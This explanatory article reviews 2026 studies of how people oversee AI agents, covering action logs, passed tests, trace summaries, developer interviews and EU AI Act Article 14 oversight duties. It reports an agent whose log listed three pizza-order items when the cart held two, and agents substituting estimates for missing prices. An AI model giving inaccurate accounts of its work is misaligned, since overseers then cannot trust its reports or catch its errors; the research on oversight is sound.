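An AI agent may take dozens of steps to plan a trip or write a program, and the person responsible often looks at the work only after the agent has finished. That person must then judge from several indicators whether the result is right. Studies from 2026 measured how well people do this, mostly with small groups and short tasks.

### What an agent's overseer sees

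Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to supervise an agent properly, someone would have to follow its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it uses and the settings it gives them, its exchanges with other programs and everything it produces. Agents generate this material faster than people can review it, so overseers also rely on shorter indicators.

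| Indicator | What it reports | What its meaning depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Steps the agent has recorded | Whether the record matches what happened |
| Summary | The main steps or the result | What it leaves out |
| Passed test | Correct results for certain inputs | Which requirements those inputs test |
| Stated confidence | How likely the agent is to be right | How often it has been right at that level of confidence |
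| Request for approval | A consequential action is next | Which actions trigger a request |

An agent's log can mislead in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used an agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart on the website held only two.

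### What a passed test depends on

A passed test is a conditional indicator because it is reassuring only about the requirements the test covers. For example, an agent's program for calculating what a gym member owes could wrongly ignore refunds and still pass if the tests don't cover them.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty program's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | Pass |
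| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | Pass |
| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Fail |

Someone could run the first two tests a hundred times with different amounts and learn nothing about refunds. How much a pass should reassure the overseer therefore depends on the share of defects that the tests can catch, but the screen shows "passed" whatever that share is. If one in five of the agent's programs is faulty and the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones, a program that passes has about a 2% chance of being faulty (2 in 82). If they catch half, the chance is 11% (10 in 90), and if they catch none, it is still 20%.

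### An experiment with silent defects

The refund defect comes from an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python six short tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, a coding agent wrote a program, which the participant could read, edit, run with new inputs or discuss with the agent. Each round included three kinds of program:

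- a correct program, which passed the supplied checks
- a program with a silent defect, which also passed
- a program with an obvious defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that a program met every requirement. Correct programs and programs with silent defects were equally common, so a program that passed at the first attempt had a 50% chance of being faulty. Participants did not know this figure, but the warning gave them a reason to look further.

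Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after misses as after repairs, averaging 4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second. Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, but this required little vigilance because they could not move on until the checks passed.

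| Group of silent defects | Repaired |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Billing task, with the refund defect | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Timetable task, with back-to-back classes wrongly merged | 1 of 12 (8%) |

Programming skill was associated with more repairs, although there were few beginners or advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with more repairs. The type of defect made a larger difference than round or skill, so the overall rate of 39% applies to these six defects and not to agents' errors in general.

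Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The repair itself must account for part of this difference. Participants also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish successes from misses.

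Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they repaired. But people who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than those who gave low ratings, so a supervisor could not use the ratings to compare people.

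The improvement in the second round has several possible causes. After the first round, participants saw which of their programs had worked, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Participants also had more practice by the second round. The three kinds of program came in the same order in both rounds, so participants who remembered where the hidden fault was could have expected it there again. In signal detection terms, people may have become better at recognising faults or just readier to suspect them. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report the false alarm rate on correct programs, which would help to separate these two explanations. However, suspicion alone would not have been enough to succeed, because participants had to repair the fault, not just report one.

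### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
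| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Only five misses were clear failures to interpret evidence on the screen. When participants produced revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

At Three Mile Island, the pressure gauge that contradicted the water level was already on the panel, but the programmers had to create the second indicator themselves by thinking of a requirement the checks might have missed and writing a test for it. They did have two facts to combine, the pass and the warning about its limits, but many acted on the pass alone. One participant ran some test cases as well as the supplied checks and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This reasoning counts the second pass as further evidence, but two passes can't show whether the solution meets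 a requirement that both sets of tests leave out.

People made some extra check in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. They seem to have improved by checking better rather than more often.

A visible failure may also have made people examine the next program more closely, but the evidence is thin. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the silent defect came directly after the obvious one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. These figures come from only 12 and six people, respectively. The difference is just significant (p = 0.046) and remains significant after adjusting for task difficulty. However, people who met the silent defect before the obvious one repaired 39%, so 50% is only a little better than usual, and the difference depends mostly on the low result from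 six people.

The counts also don't quite match. The paper gives a 40% repair rate for all silent defects that followed an obvious one, which would be 14 of 35, but the repairs in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing repair belongs to the group of six, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Redesigning the agent's record

A clearer trace, or record of the agent's steps, might help people find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent works in a web browser while a person reviews its plan, actions and screenshots.

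In the first study, participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive.

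The second study compared three kinds of summary. People saw a completed task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The summaries covered different tasks, which may account for some of the differences. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one of the steps, and a flowchart leaves out the details that would reveal it.

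For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked the two. A green tick meant that the agent had recorded a requirement as met, a yellow question mark meant unknown and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers derived these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a tick could be no more reliable than the trace, and a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got one.

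Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
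| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign did not help people catch more wrong answers. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. People found errors faster with the redesign, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. The average confidence for each design is based on only 11 judgements, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Participants could use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two designs.

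People did better with another interface, though on an easier task. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two traces, one shown in their new interface and one in an existing dashboard. People answered 93% of the questions correctly with the new interface, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard average would be about 84%.

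Participants answered questions about things such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, but they did not have to decide whether its work was right. The study therefore shows that a better layout helps people look up facts in a trace, but not that it helps them catch errors.

### Overseeing agents at work

Laboratory participants have little to lose if they miss a defect. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 professional software developers, most of whom used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Instead, they wrote instructions and agreed on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result.

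During the review, many people relied on shortcuts. They assumed that passing tests guaranteed the code was correct and that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done. Several skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library well. Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of code for serious work.

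One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement between agents, like agreement between alarms, is weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. An ambiguous prompt, for example, could mislead both agents.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews show that experienced people use the same shortcut as the participants who missed silent defects, but the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The shortcut may work better for developers who have written good tests. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers.

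Oversight can also be a routine part of another job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything. They were also unsure what counted as a good answer. One tutor realised they had treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another.

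After two months, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page for discussing cases with other tutors. They also changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments. The tutors liked the filter and the discussions, but still doubted that their reviews mattered.

This study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not their accuracy, so its relevance to error rates is an inference. People learn how much to rely on an indicator by finding out whether their judgements were right, and these tutors had little chance to do so. Someone whose standard changes from one chat to the next will also be less accurate, even if each standard is reasonable.

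### Few experiments combine AI indicators

Few experiments vary which AI indicators people see together. The closest example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), concerns fact-checking instead of agents. People judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate, with help from a second AI system. Each of ten groups saw a different version of that help, which could include search results, selected evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

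The researchers focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences about which the AI checker was least confident. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, while people without help were right on 71.3%. Showing people only the search results and evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on the checker too much. The best procedure had people judge these 280 sentences using the evidence and used the checker's verdicts for the rest. Its overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone.

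A verdict is the machine's combination of the evidence, so these results are consistent with the earlier finding that pilots did worst with inaccurate commands. But as people improved with practice, showing them evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

Other experiments varied two or three indicators at a time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI system expressed high certainty, but the type of explanation made no difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI prediction raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving their accuracy.

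Explanations were more useful in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI partners. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate answer changes by 12%, while the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people changed their answers. This is consistent with the result on certainty, which came from an experiment that measured how sure people felt rather than whether they changed their answers.

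When an AI is wrong, its help may add little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model's help clearly raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions it had answered correctly but brought no meaningful gain on the other 76.

None of these experiments tested whether people interpret a passed test differently when they know what it covers. Researchers could show all participants the same passed test and give half of them a list of the requirements it did not cover. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest displaying this kind of information but have not tested the idea.

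### What comes from plants and cockpits

Some errors from earlier accidents and experiments now have direct counterparts in studies of agents. For others, the case still depends on analogy.

| Error in plants or cockpits | Evidence from people overseeing agents |
|---|---|
| Taking a silent alarm as proof that all is well | Measured: people missed most silent defects in programs that had passed the checks |
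| Trusting the record of a command over the actual state | One observed case, the pizza order |
| Treating sources with shared faults as independent | One developer's account, with no error rate |
| Misreading an indicator because of the mode | Not measured in these studies |
| Missing one signal in a flood of others | Complaints about long traces, but no test of different amounts |

Mode errors seem likely with agents. A log entry such as "records deleted" is harmless if the agent is working on a test copy of a database but serious if it is working on the live one. An overseer who loses track of which database the agent is using could misread every later entry, like a pilot who is mistaken about the autopilot's mode. But these studies didn't change the agent's mode or ask people to identify it, so how often overseers make this error is unknown.

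The measured error rates may not apply to ordinary work either. In the programming experiment, two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and in the final Magentic-UI study, half the answers were. Research on automatic aids suggests that people check less when failures are rare, so they may miss a larger share of a reliable agent's errors. But one programmer said the tasks had felt unimportant and they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

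### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to support this kind of judgement. Under the current text of its human oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply each system in a way that enables its overseers "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the tools available for interpreting it. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum accuracy for overseers' judgements.

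The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as in law enforcement. Separate confirmation matters because the two-person crews in earlier experiments did no better than individuals when both members had the same automatic aid.

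These duties do not apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although separate terms apply to those meant for public authorities. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, so many of the uses in these studies would probably fall outside the article.

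The law also does not specify how a provider should show that people can interpret a system's output. Technical standards could set out a method, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.
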